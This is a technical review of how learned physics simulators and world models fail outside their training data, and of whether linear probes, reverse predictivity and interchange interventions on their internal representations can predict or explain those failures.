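# Predicting Out-of-Distribution Failure of Learned Simulators from Their Internal Representations

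## What does it mean for a learned simulator to fail outside its training data?

A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that predicts how a system will change. Engineers train it on recordings of the system (a pendulum swinging, a robot arm pushing a block), often together with the actions that someone took. They then use it in place of the real system, feeding its predictions back in as inputs. Robots plan with such models, and researchers test robot control software in them. A conventional physics simulator uses equations that a person wrote, whereas a learned one uses whatever rule it acquired in training. Several rules can fit the same recordings, and two that agree closely under conditions like those in the training data may differ elsewhere. Researchers call inputs or states unlike the training data out of distribution, or OOD. A model's error on familiar data is a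 poor guide to its OOD error, so some researchers look for a better one in the model's internal representations.

### The parts of a learned simulator

An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, the internal vector of activations from which the model makes its prediction. A predictor then computes the next latent state from the current one and usually an action. A decoder can turn the predicted latent state back into an image, or a planner can use it directly to choose actions.

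A small network that predicts a pendulum's motion is about the simplest case. It takes the angle and angular velocity and predicts their values a hundredth of a second later. The input is already the physical state, so the encoder and decoder do almost nothing, and the activations of a hidden layer serve as the latent state.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model of the same name that takes pixels as input. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts future latent states instead of future pixels. Its encoder, a vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, compresses a 224 by 224 pixel image into a vector of 192 numbers. A second transformer, with about 10 million parameters, predicts the next frame's vector from the actions and the vectors of up to three recent frames. The working model has no decoder, but Maes and colleagues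 trained one separately to see what the vectors contain. When they added image reconstruction to the model's training, planning success on a block-pushing task fell from 96% to 86%.

The training objective is the loss that training minimises. For LeWorldModel it is

loss = ‖predicted next vector − actual next vector‖² + λ · SIGReg

With squared error alone, the encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by mapping every image to the same vector. SIGReg penalises this collapse by projecting the latent vectors onto 1,024 random directions and measuring how far their distribution along each direction departs from a bell curve. The SIGReg term has a default weight λ of 0.1. The loss has no terms for positions, angles or forces.

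To plan, LeWorldModel encodes the current image and an image of the goal as vectors. In Push-T, where an agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position, the planner draws 300 random action sequences and runs each through the predictor for five steps. It keeps the 30 sequences whose predicted end states are closest to the goal vector, draws new ones around them, and repeats this up to 30 times. The agent then carries out the best sequence, and the planner starts again from a new image.

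Planning therefore depends on a rollout, a multi-step prediction in which the model takes its own outputs as its next inputs. The training loss measures only one-step error, the error of a single prediction from a true state. A rollout can still be inaccurate when one-step error is low, because small errors feed back into the model's inputs and can grow.

### A pendulum outside its range

The angular acceleration of a frictionless pendulum is −(g/L) sin θ, where g is gravity, L is the length of the rod and θ is the angle. Suppose a network was trained only on swings of up to 10 degrees and learned −(g/L) θ instead. At 10 degrees, its predicted acceleration is 0.5% too large, an error that measurement noise would easily hide. The error grows to 4.7% at 30 degrees, 21% at 60 degrees and 57% at 90 degrees. When the pendulum is balanced upside down, the true acceleration is zero, but the network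 predicts a larger acceleration than at any smaller angle. More training on the same swings would hardly help, because the two formulas give nearly the same results at those angles.

Even the failure at 90 degrees produces only a small one-step error, about 0.016 degrees for a one-metre pendulum and a time step of a hundredth of a second. The error builds up over a rollout because every swing takes the same time under the network's rule, while a real pendulum takes longer to complete wider swings, about 7% longer at 60 degrees. A rollout from 60 degrees therefore gets ahead of the real pendulum by about 7% of a cycle per swing, and after about seven swings the two are on opposite sides. From 10 degrees, the rollout takes about 260 swings to get that far ahead.

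A network may learn the more complex of two rules even when its training data give it little reason to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six pretrained video generators to show an object hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They used 5,206 training videos and a loss with no physics in it, and the nonlinear terms made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in those videos. They then tested the models on an object released from various angles without any shaking. A real pendulum's period is 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10, while the linear rule keeps it constant. Given two seconds of true motion to start from, five of the six models came closer to the real lengthening than to a constant period. From a single still frame, only one model did, and only in three of four random seeds. Another, Hunyuan, left the object frozen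 in mid-air when given the still frame but showed it swinging properly when given two seconds of motion.

So Hunyuan had the right law but failed to infer the state from one picture. Li and colleagues treat the law, the inferred state and how that state is carried through a rollout as three separate sources of error. Their test is lenient, since a prediction passes if it is closer to the truth than to the linear rule. The pretraining videos may also have included many swinging objects, although none of the six models produced a normal swing before adaptation.

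### Four kinds of shift

"Outside the training data" covers several situations, and a model can cope with one and fail in another.

| Shift | What differs from training | Pendulum network | LeWorldModel on Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The look of the scene | A red bob instead of a black one, if the input is an image | A block of another colour |
| Physical parameters | The rule by which the state changes | A rod twice as long, so that the period grows by 41% | A more slippery block |
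| State range | The states themselves, under the same rule | A release from 90 degrees | A block in a corner that no recording shows |
| Self-induced | States that come from the model's errors or the planner's choices | A rollout that gains energy and drifts past 10 degrees | An action sequence unlike any in the recordings |

A parameter shift can make accurate prediction impossible. If the network receives only the angle and the velocity, the same input has different correct outputs for the short and long rods, so no single output can match both. The self-induced shift is easy to overlook because the starting state may be ordinary. Even from such a state, a planner searching for action sequences with high predicted scores can choose one that scores well because the model is wrong about it.

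Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested shifts of range in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. They built a two-dimensional simulator of coloured balls that move steadily, collide or fall. They trained video generators on its output from scratch, so that no unknown pretraining data could interfere. The training sets held 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos, and the main models had between 22 and 310 million parameters. Each model received three frames, enough to determine the velocity, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. The OOD tests used sizes and speeds beyond the training range.

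For steady motion at speeds within the training range, the velocity error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos. This is close to perfect, since the measuring procedure alone contributes an error of 0.010. At speeds outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427. Increasing scale did not consistently reduce this error. One mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its data grew a hundredfold. These models generate all the frames of a clip together, so the errors cannot come from feeding predictions back step by step.

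Kang and colleagues also looked at what the models did instead of following the law. They trained one on fast balls moving in both directions and then showed it slow ones. In its predictions, some of the slow balls reversed direction just after the given frames, apparently because a fast ball going the other way was the nearest match in the training data. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square, and the same kind of change occurred in all 1,400 such test cases. From such pairings they infer that the models match by colour first, then size, then velocity, then shape. This suggests that changing only an object's appearance can alter its predicted motion, since a model that matches by colour may copy the speed of training clips with the same colour.

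A learned simulator's error on new states depends heavily on where those states lie relative to the training data. When Kang and colleagues removed a range of speeds from the training data for collisions, the error within that range stayed close to the ordinary error as long as training data surrounded it. Beyond the outer edge of the data, the error was large. The results for new combinations of familiar objects differed from those for new speeds. As the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that human judges found physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10% on combinations held out of training. The team's project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, reports that they also tried to reduce OOD error by supplying the initial state as numbers or text alongside the frames, but the error rose slightly with numbers and considerably with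 text.

Later results for standard generators are mostly similar. In *Learning How the World Evolves*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same simulator for five tasks, and their diffusion baseline again failed outside the training range, where its average position error was 0.369, compared with 0.069 inside. Their own model's error rose only from 0.044 to 0.057. It measures velocity and acceleration from the first three frames, integrates them forward by a fixed formula and learns only a correction. The formula is already the right law for steady motion and free fall, so the model's success there comes more from its design than from training. Collisions are a better test of what it learned, because velocity jumps on impact and the correction has to supply the jump. The model's error after impact rose from 0.063 inside the training range to 0.104 outside, while the baseline's rose from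 0.070 to 0.333. All of these results come from simple simulated scenes.

Still images show a similar pattern. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found in controlled experiments that accuracy on size and position fell within a few pixels of leaving the training range, and that accuracy on object counts outside the range reached only about 50%. Results for rotation varied widely with the random seed, so the training data and architecture alone would not have been enough to predict them.

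### How researchers score a failure

Rollout error, the distance between predicted and true states over time, is the most direct score, but it requires knowing the true states. When nobody can extract them from the video, people count correct or plausible outputs instead, as Kang's judges did. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), expert viewers found at least one physical error in 83.3% of third-person and 93.5% of first-person clips from five leading video generators. The study chose scenes for their physics rather than their distance from the training data, so it measures how common errors are but not whether unfamiliarity causes them.

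The natural score for a model used in planning is planning success, the share of attempts that reach the goal. This score can compare models differently from other measures. In Two-Room, a simple task in which an agent walks through a door, LeWorldModel has lower planning success than another model, PLDM, even though the agent's position is just as easy to read from LeWorldModel's latent state.

Similar success rates can also hide differences in how policies fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) compared the failures of robot control policies in a reference environment with their failures in learned simulators. The main test covered seven learned simulators, five policies and 20 two-armed tasks, with 50 runs of each policy on each task. DW05, the simulator that best tracked which policies succeed, had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference success rates. Its correlation for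 the stage of the task at which policies fail was 0.052. Repeating the reference runs gave correlations of 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for failure stage, so chance variation does not explain the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also selected 60 pairs of neighbouring scene conditions between which a policy's reliability changed sharply. The seven learned simulators understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one case, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was turned by 20 degrees, but four of the simulators showed an improvement. A simulator with this fault makes a robot look safer than it is, and an average success rate may not reveal the fault.

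### Three kinds of prediction

A forecast predicts OOD behaviour using only the frozen model and data like its training data. An example would be predicting that the pendulum network's force will be 57% too strong at 90 degrees after examining only the network and the 10-degree swings. A shift test needs samples from the new conditions, but not the outcome it predicts. Measuring one-step error at 90 degrees to predict how far a long rollout will stray is a shift test. This can be very useful, but only once someone has data from 90 degrees.

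A runtime warning is a score computed while the model is in use to flag an upcoming failure. Maes and colleagues tested one candidate, the gap between what LeWorldModel predicts and what then happens. In all three environments, the gap rose significantly when objects jumped to random places, but not significantly when an object changed colour. This score can be computed only after the strange frame arrives, so it detects that something odd has already happened. A separate test is needed to show whether it also warns of a later failure.

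The cheapest forecast would be ordinary test error, and Kang's numbers speak against it, because scale nearly halved the familiar error without any steady effect on the OOD error. Hence the interest in internal measurements, of which the most common is the probe. A researcher freezes the model, collects its activations on inputs where some quantity is known, and fits a small model, usually linear, that recovers the quantity from the activations. The score on held-out data is often R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe explains:

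R² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − mean)²

R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that always outputs the mean, and negative for a worse one. Maes and colleagues instead report the correlation r, which ignores errors of scale and offset and so can make a probe look more accurate than it is on new data. Their linear probes reach a correlation of 0.986 for the block's position in Push-T and 0.902 for its angle. In a three-dimensional task with a cube, the correlation is 0.062 for the cube's rotation about the vertical axis.

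Suppose someone trains 20 pendulum networks, takes one internal measurement of each, and finds that it has a correlation of 0.9 with their errors at 90 degrees. The measurement is then a good reason to prefer some networks to others, but it can't be used to identify which of the chosen network's predictions will be wrong, because it is the same for all of them. The correlation is also based on only 20 data points, however many inputs each network processed. If ten of the networks were trained with a different objective, the correlation may only reflect a difference between the two groups.

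A good warning score may not rank models correctly either. If one model's latent vectors are twice as long as another's, its squared prediction errors are four times as large even when both predict equally well. A warning also needs a threshold, and a correlation across models doesn't measure how many false alarms that threshold causes. If 10 predictions in 1,000 fail, a score that catches 9 of them and raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest will produce 108 alarms, 99 of them false.

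## What does it show that a probe can read a physical quantity from the model?

A probe that reads a quantity accurately does not by itself show that the model has learned the physics of that quantity or will remain accurate under new conditions. A probe can also score highly on an untrained network, and LeWorldModel's results in Two-Room showed that a readable position does not guarantee good planning.

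### The case for probes

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that a simple probe is nevertheless the right instrument for finding out what physics a simulator has learned. In their method, PhyIP, they train a network only to predict the next state, freeze it, and fit

ŝ(t+1) = W h(t) + b

Here h(t) is the vector of activations at time t, and ŝ(t+1) is the probe's estimate of a physical quantity one step later. The weights W and b are the same at every time step. A probe with separate weights for each step was more accurate in their tests, but some of that accuracy may come from the probe's additional weights rather than from the network. They fit the probe on familiar simulations, then test it on simulations with physical parameters that neither the network nor the probe was trained on, such as one of a gas that cools at a different rate.

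The supernova simulation in Internò and colleagues' study, which all four of their networks predicted badly, shows most clearly why the network should be frozen during probing. On new conditions, a probe on the frozen network estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of 140%. When they let a whole network adapt to the task of reporting the energy, the average error dropped to 18%. The network learned to report the energy during the test, so the lower error doesn't show that the simulator had already encoded it. They make the same argument in a dispute over networks trained on planetary orbits.

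### A bound on the probe's error

Internò and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect linear probes to work. Suppose that the simulator adds an update g(h) to the current state x, and that g(0) = 0, so that zero activations mean no change. If the simulator predicts well, g(h) must be close to the true change Δx. If g is also nearly linear, a linear map of the activations gives Δx, and a second linear map turns Δx into the approximate change Δs of any smooth quantity s. Their bound is

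E‖W h − Δs‖² ≤ C₁ ε + C₂ K² Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

The left side is the expected squared error of the best fixed linear probe. On the right, ε is the simulator's mean squared one-step error, Var(x) is the spread of the states, and Δt is the time step. K measures how much the quantity's slope varies from state to state, and is zero when the quantity is linear in the state. C₁ and C₂ depend on how steep the quantity is and how large the simulator's updates are.

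The bound implies that if the one-step error ε is small and the quantity is nearly linear, some linear probe can read the quantity. A working probe does not imply a small error, because a network that merely copied the current state into its activations would allow a perfect readout of position, however badly it predicted motion. But if no linear probe works for a nearly linear quantity, the one-step error on the same data must be substantial, provided the assumptions hold. A low error on familiar data does not guarantee that a probe will work on other data.

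The assumption that g is nearly linear is strong. The proof replaces g with its linear approximation around zero activations and takes the resulting error to be about ε. A deep network need not be nearly linear over the activations that occur in practice. In a U-Net, one of the network types tested, connections also carry detail around the probed layer, so the update depends on more than h.

The pendulum shows how little the bound guarantees. For a rod of length one, the kinetic energy per unit of mass is half the square of the angular velocity. Its slope is the angular velocity, which averages zero over a symmetrical swing. The proof builds its probe from the average slope, so the probe's weights are all zero and it reads nothing even from a perfect simulator. The bound still holds because the term with K is large enough to cover the error. Total energy has the opposite problem, because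 a probe can be perfect even when the simulator is bad. In a frictionless pendulum, total energy never changes, so Δs is always zero and a probe with zero weights predicts it perfectly for any simulator. Internò and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by probing the quantity itself instead of its change, but their bound covers only the change.

### Probe error and prediction error in simulated gases

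Internò and colleagues trained four kinds of network on simulations from a public collection called The Well. Two were U-Nets, which process a grid with local filters at several resolutions. The other two, FNO and TFNO, were Fourier neural operators, which represent the grid as a sum of waves. The probe applied the same weights at every grid point and summed the results to estimate the total internal energy. All the numbers below are for unfamiliar conditions: nine new cooling rates for a turbulent layer of gas, and three new phases in the evolution of a red supergiant star.

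| Network | Turbulent layer: probe error | Turbulent layer: one-step error | Red supergiant: probe error | Red supergiant: one-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNetConvNext | 36.9% | 0.20 | 18.2% | 0.02 |
| UNetClassic | 42.3% | 0.26 | 25.6% | 0.09 |
| FNO | 76.0% | 0.49 | 95.1% | 0.05 |
| TFNO | 89.7% | 0.58 | 92.5% | 0.04 |

In the turbulent layer, the four networks rank in the same order by probe error as by prediction error, with smaller probe errors going with better predictions. Two rankings of four networks would match by chance one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best. The rankings also no longer match if the probes are scored by their correlation with the true energy, because TFNO (0.67) then moves ahead of FNO (0.61).

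For the red supergiant, the networks with the most accurate probes are not always the ones that predict best. Internò and colleagues regard the supergiant as their strongest validation, which is fair for UNetConvNext, the best network on both measures. But UNetClassic has the second-best probe and the worst predictions, while FNO and TFNO predict better even though their probes are wrong by more than 90%, so using the probe to choose among these three would select the worst simulator.

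Both errors in each pair come from the new conditions, so this is a shift test, and even perfect agreement between them would not have made the probe a forecast. The test also saves little work, since anyone who can compute the true energy one step ahead already has the true next state and can measure the one-step error directly. The probe would be more useful if its error on new data predicted how far a long rollout strays from the true trajectory, but the comparison here covers only single steps.

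### Why an untrained network can pass

Two of the same researchers later co-wrote a paper arguing against relying on such probes. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that a high R² can result simply from the large number of activations.

A linear probe can approximate a pendulum's energy from the activations of an untrained network with random weights, if the hidden layer is wide enough. Each hidden unit computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the angle and velocity. One might respond mostly to swings on the left, another to fast motion near the bottom. The probe multiplies each response by a weight and adds up the results. Given enough differently shaped responses, this sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the angle and velocity, including the energy. Only the probe's weights are fitted to pendulum data.

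The proof works much like an opinion poll. Imagine every feature that the random network could possibly have contained, and suppose that the quantity equals a weighted average over all of them. A real network contains only d of these features, drawn at random. The same weighted average over the sample estimates the full average, and its expected squared error for k quantities is at most

k K² R² / d

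In this formula, K is the largest value a feature can take (unrelated to the K in the earlier bound), and R measures how large the weights in the average have to be. R is large for quantities that vary in ways the random features capture poorly. If there are two quantities, with K = 1 and R = 3, a layer of 1,800 random features reduces the expected error to 0.01, and doubling the width halves that error.

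This holds only if the quantity is a function of the input, so a probe cannot read a ball's velocity from a single still image, no matter how many random features it has. The proof also shows only that good weights exist, and a real probe has to find them from a limited number of examples.

### Looking from the quantities to the activations

A stricter test is to ask how much of the representation the physical quantities account for. Kutluozen and colleagues reserve the term "linear world model" for a network whose activations are mostly a linear function of the quantities, with little left over. Their first measure, reverse predictivity, swaps the roles in an ordinary probe and predicts the activations from the quantities:

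reverse R² = 1 − Σ‖activations − prediction from the quantities‖² / Σ‖activations − their mean‖²

Their second measure, spectral concentration, uses principal components, which are the directions in activation space along which the activations vary most, in descending order. With r independent quantities, one takes the first r components and averages the share of each that the quantities explain linearly:

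spectral concentration = (1/r) Σ R²(component i, predicted from the quantities), for i = 1 to r

Suppose a network has four activations. Two equal the horizontal and vertical position of a ball, each with variance 1. The other two follow the lighting, which has nothing to do with the position. The results depend on how strongly the lighting activations vary:

| Measure | Lighting variance 0.25 each | Lighting variance 4 each |
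|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (forward) R² for position | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse R² | 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 | 2 / 10 = 0.2 |
| Highest possible reverse R² | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spectral concentration | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary probe scores perfectly in both cases because it ignores the lighting. In the second case, lighting accounts for 80% of the variance and takes up both leading components. The third row gives a ceiling that Kutluozen and colleagues derive. The share of activation variance that r quantities explain can never exceed the share in the first r components. They recommend reporting reverse R² alongside this ceiling, because a network with many equally active directions cannot have a high reverse R², whatever it has learned.

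The ceiling on reverse R² matters for simulators such as LeWorldModel, whose SIGReg term pushes the latent space toward the same bell curve in every direction. If training achieved this exactly, all 192 directions would have the same variance, and an agent's two coordinates could account for at most 2/192 of the total, or about 1%. A low reverse R² in such a model would reflect the training objective and be weak evidence of how well the model had encoded the agent's position.

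### A simulation with known answers

Kutluozen and colleagues checked their measures on an artificial system. Each data point was a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, which they passed through 256 fixed random cosine waves and then a two-layer network, whose width they varied from 4 to 1,024. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output the original pair, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

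By a width of about 100, the untrained networks had a forward R² close to 1, so an ordinary probe could no longer distinguish them from the trained ones. Reverse R² still differed between them. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay and 0.78 for those trained without it, though both had a forward R² of 1.000. For untrained networks, it levelled off at about 0.2. Weight decay probably raises reverse R² because reading from a low-variance direction requires large weights, so the penalty favours putting the two numbers in the directions that vary most. Spectral concentration separated the networks less reliably. It was close to 1 for both kinds of trained network, but rose from 0.31 to 0.71 for untrained ones as their width increased from 64 to 1,024.

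They also tested a shift in state range by fitting probes on points within a distance of 0.8 from the centre and testing them on points further out. At the largest width, the R² on the outer points was 1.000 with weight decay and 0.996 without. Untrained networks did worse when narrow but came close to the trained ones when wide. The two kinds of trained network differed greatly in reverse R² but hardly at all in probe accuracy outside the training range. This result doesn't support the argument by Kutluozen and colleagues that the structure a probe ignores can govern a model's behaviour under new conditions, though they may be right. The test covered only the probe's readings, since none of these networks predicts a next state.

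### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues tested where real networks fall between the two extremes. They drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, with four people and two animals whose positions they controlled. They then probed six vision transformers that others had trained by classification, by matching images to text, or without labels. These models are image encoders, not simulators, but simulators often contain similar encoders.

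For the positions, DINOv3-B/16, an encoder trained without labels, had a forward R² of 0.91, a reverse R² of 0.19 and a spectral concentration of 0.26. The same architecture with random weights had 0.66, 0.02 and 0.03. All six transformers beat their untrained versions on all three measures. They were still far from being linear world models, because the positions accounted for only about a quarter to a half of the variance that the ceiling allowed. Better decoding did not necessarily mean a larger share of the variance. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

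Kutluozen and colleagues also tested whether probes survive a change of appearance, by fitting a probe on one style and applying it to the other after subtracting each style's average activations. With DINOv3-B/16 features averaged over the image, the correlation between estimated and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained version, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The advantage from training DINOv3 therefore survived the change of style, but this was not true of every encoder. CLIP, which was trained on images and text, transferred with a correlation of 0.34, hardly better than its untrained version at 0.31. ResNet-50, an older type of network than the transformers they tested, transferred worse after training (0.27) than before it (0.46).

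These correlations also hide large errors of scale. With DINOv3's single summary vector instead of averaged features, the R² in the new style was −58.8. Kutluozen and colleagues used half of the images in the new style to rescale the probe's output, which raised R² to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other. So the probe's outputs still partly tracked which objects lay further left or right, but the values were useless without data from the new conditions to rescale them.

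On an earlier set of cartoon faces, linear probes fitted on a limited range of face sizes and tested outside that range had an R² of 0.96 for the trained encoder and 0.20 for the untrained one. For skin hue, both scores were negative. Hue is circular, with the largest value next to the smallest, and a linear probe cannot represent that. A probe's success on one quantity is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same network under the same kind of shift.

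### Controls

Three controls help separate what a network learned in training from what a probe could have read without it. The first is to shuffle the labels before fitting the probe. The score on new data should then be close to zero, and a higher score suggests a fault in the procedure, such as near-copies of training examples in the test set. The second is to fit a probe to the raw inputs, which shows how much was readable before the network processed them. The third is to fit a probe to an untrained network of the same architecture, which shows how much random features and the way the architecture arranges its input contribute to the score.

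Each control needs as much care as the probe itself. Kutluozen and colleagues first fitted all their probes with the same penalty on large weights, and the probe on untrained DINOv3-B/16 reached an R² of only 0.33. When they chose the penalty separately for each network, that score doubled to 0.66, while the trained network's score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The shared penalty had therefore made the effect of training look much larger than it was. The untrained network's activations have much less variance, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and the shared penalty suppressed those weights.

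The raw-input control in the gas experiments of Internò and colleagues has a related weakness that makes the comparison favour the network. In the turbulent layer, their raw-input probe was wrong by 58.5%, compared with 36.9% for the best network. But the internal energy of this gas is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the grid, and pressure is one of the inputs. A probe of the same form as PhyIP's, with weights shared across the grid, could calculate the current energy exactly from the raw input by putting a weight of 1.5 on the pressure. The control instead had a separate weight for each of four inputs at each point of a 128 by 128 grid, or 65,536 in all, which is far harder to fit.

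This also affects how much we can conclude from the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the probe. They searched for a short equation that reproduced the probe's output and found that energy is about 1.48 times pressure, which is within 2% of the correct law. But this may show only that the pressure was still present at the probed layer. For the red supergiant, the search added a term proportional to density times the square of the radial velocity. They interpret this term as a correction for kinetic energy, although the probe's target was internal energy, which excludes the flow's kinetic energy. Their comparisons do not include an untrained network, so they do not rule out the random-features objection for these results.

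Reverse predictivity needs controls as well. On dSprites, a set of simple images of single shapes, Kutluozen and colleagues found a reverse R² of 0.61 for untrained DINOv3-B/16 and 0.09 for the trained version. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in such simple images, so an untrained network whose representation stays close to its input scores well. On 3D Shapes, another simple set, the raw pixels reached 0.84.

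### Probing a video generator

In *RIGIDBENCH*, Jain and Wu (2026) applied the untrained and shuffled-label controls to a working simulator. They rendered 5,000 videos of everyday objects that fall, bounce, roll and collide, and recorded the exact physical state in every frame. They fed noisy versions of these videos to Wan 2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, and stored its activations after each of its 30 blocks at five noise levels. They averaged the activations over the part of the image that each object covered, and the probe predicted the object's position from the resulting vector of 3,072 numbers. They fitted and tested each probe on separate videos. The table gives the average R² over all blocks and noise levels.

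| Network | Linear probe | Small nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Wan | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Wan as released | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Wan after further training on the 5,000 videos | 0.79 | 0.92 |

With shuffled labels, every score was close to zero, so the probes were not scoring well by fitting noise. The untrained network scored 0.39 because Wan receives compressed video laid out as a grid, and some information about position passes through even random weights. A nonlinear probe recovers enough of this information to score higher on the untrained network than a linear probe does on the released one. A report of "R² = 0.77 for position" would therefore mean very little unless it also gave the type of probe and the untrained network's score.

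A high probe score for position also doesn't show that a model represents velocity, which a simulator needs to predict motion. Two balls at the same height, one rising and one falling, will soon be in different places. The linear probes could not recover velocity from Wan. Their average R² was −15, and the best of the 150 combinations of block and noise level reached only −1.5. Nonlinear probes reached 0.28 at best. Wan may still represent velocity in a form that these probes missed, for instance by spreading it over several moments of the video, since each probe used data from only one moment.

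The further training improved Wan's predictions along with its probe scores. Its error in following objects' true paths, measured relative to how far the objects move, fell from 2.64 to 2.11, and from 1.98 to 1.48 on test clips in which both the scene and the objects were new. This compares two versions of one model, and the same training may have caused both improvements independently. The probes also used the same videos Wan had trained on, so the higher probe score may not carry over to new scenes. None of these scores shows whether Wan's own predictions depend on the position information that the probes found. Jain and Wu tested that separately by removing the information from the activations.

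## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Researchers can test whether a simulator's predictions depend on a quantity by removing it from the activations, as Jain and Wu did with position. They can also use an interchange intervention, which replaces part of one input's activations with the matching part from another input. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) uses interchange interventions to argue that simulators often encode energy and other conserved quantities without using them to predict.

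### Overwriting one direction

The procedure starts with a frozen simulator and a conserved quantity φ, a function of the state that stays constant along true trajectories. Liao and Cao fit a linear probe for φ at the hidden layer where such a probe works best. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, give a direction u in activation space. They then draw two states at random, a target s and a donor s′, and replace the target's component along u with the donor's:

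edited h = h(s) + [u·h(s′) − u·h(s)] u

Everything at right angles to u stays as it was. The rest of the network then runs forward for one step. Let Δg be the change that the edit causes in some number g taken from the output, and let Δφ = φ(s′) − φ(s) be the difference between the donor's value and the target's. The score, calculated over many pairs, is

τ = correlation between Δg and Δφ

τ is near 1 when the output follows the donor's value and near 0 when it does not. Liao and Cao also report the slope of Δg against Δφ, which measures the size of the effect. As controls, they repeat the procedure with a probe fitted to shuffled values and with a random direction, both of which should give a τ of about zero. They use one step instead of a rollout so that errors that grow over time are not mixed with the effect of the edit.

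Suppose that a hidden layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and that φ is their sum. The direction u is then (1, 1)/√2. Take a target with activations (1, 3), whose sum is 4, and a donor with (4, 2), whose sum is 6. The overwrite adds 1 to each of the target's activations, giving (2, 4), and the probe now reads 6. The effect on the output depends on what the rest of the network computes:

| Output | Before the edit | After the edit | Slope | τ over many pairs |
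|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂ | −2 | −2 | 0 | Undefined, since the output never changes |
| h₁ + h₂ | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h₁ − 2h₂ | −5 | −6 | −0.5 | −1 |

An output of h₁ alone has a perfect τ even though it is not a function of the sum. In a linear network, τ is 1 or −1 for any output that changes when the activations move along u, however small the change. Interpreting τ therefore requires the slope and the comparison with a random direction.

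### Energy in a pendulum, a wave and a fluid

Liao and Cao's main test uses a small network that predicts a pendulum's next state from its angle and velocity. A linear probe reads the energy with an R² of 1.00. When they overwrote the energy direction and measured one coordinate of the predicted next state, τ was −0.01 and the slope rounded to 0.0000, about a third of the slope for a random direction. The slope also stayed near the random level in both hidden layers and when they overwrote 5 or 16 directions instead of one.

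They then trained a head (a small additional output network) on the same frozen activations to predict the pendulum's turning point. This is the largest angle the pendulum reaches, and it depends only on the energy. The same edit now gave a τ of 0.97 and a slope 25 times that of a random direction. The table shows this comparison for several systems, and for most of them the last column comes from such a head.

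| System and quantity | Probe R² | τ for the predicted next state | τ for an output trained on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Central force, angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Kepler orbit, angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Kepler orbit, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Wave equation, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
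| Poseidon-B, kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The wave equation row combines results from two networks. The R² of 0.99 comes from a network trained to output the energy. A probe on the simulator, which was trained to predict the wave's next state, reached an R² of only 0.13. The simulator hardly encoded energy in a linear form, so it is not an example of a network that encodes energy without using it.

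The central-force and Kepler systems follow the same inverse-square law, but τ for angular momentum is 1.00 in one and 0.35 in the other. Liao and Cao mistakenly call the Kepler system chaotic. Two bodies that attract each other under this law move on fixed ellipses, parabolas or hyperbolas, and small differences between bound orbits grow steadily instead of exponentially. Chaos therefore can't explain why energy was harder to read in this system. τ seems to depend on both the physics and details such as which orbits they sampled.

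Liao and Cao tested Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model of fluids and similar systems that other researchers had trained, on 512 simulated flows. Overwriting the kinetic energy at the network's bottleneck, its most compressed layer, hardly affected the predicted flow. But Poseidon-B is a U-Net, so some information bypasses the bottleneck, and an edit there may have little effect even if the model uses the kinetic energy. They also edited a layer close to the output, where changing the kinetic energy still had almost no effect (a slope of 0.0002). Editing the total of one velocity component in that layer gave a slope of 0.158, about seven times that of a random direction.

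### Does the objective decide?

Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a model uses a quantity. Their pendulum experiment is weak evidence for this, because they never changed the simulator's own training. They left the simulator as it was and added an output whose task was to compute something equivalent to energy.

Some of the new output's dependence on the energy direction is built in. If the head were the probe itself, with weights w, the edit would change its output by exactly w·h(s′) − w·h(s), which is the probe's estimate of Δφ. τ would then be close to 1 for any quantity the probe reads accurately, even in an untrained network. The real head is a small network that could use other directions, so a high τ isn't guaranteed, but a head that outputs the turning point has to get the energy from the activations.

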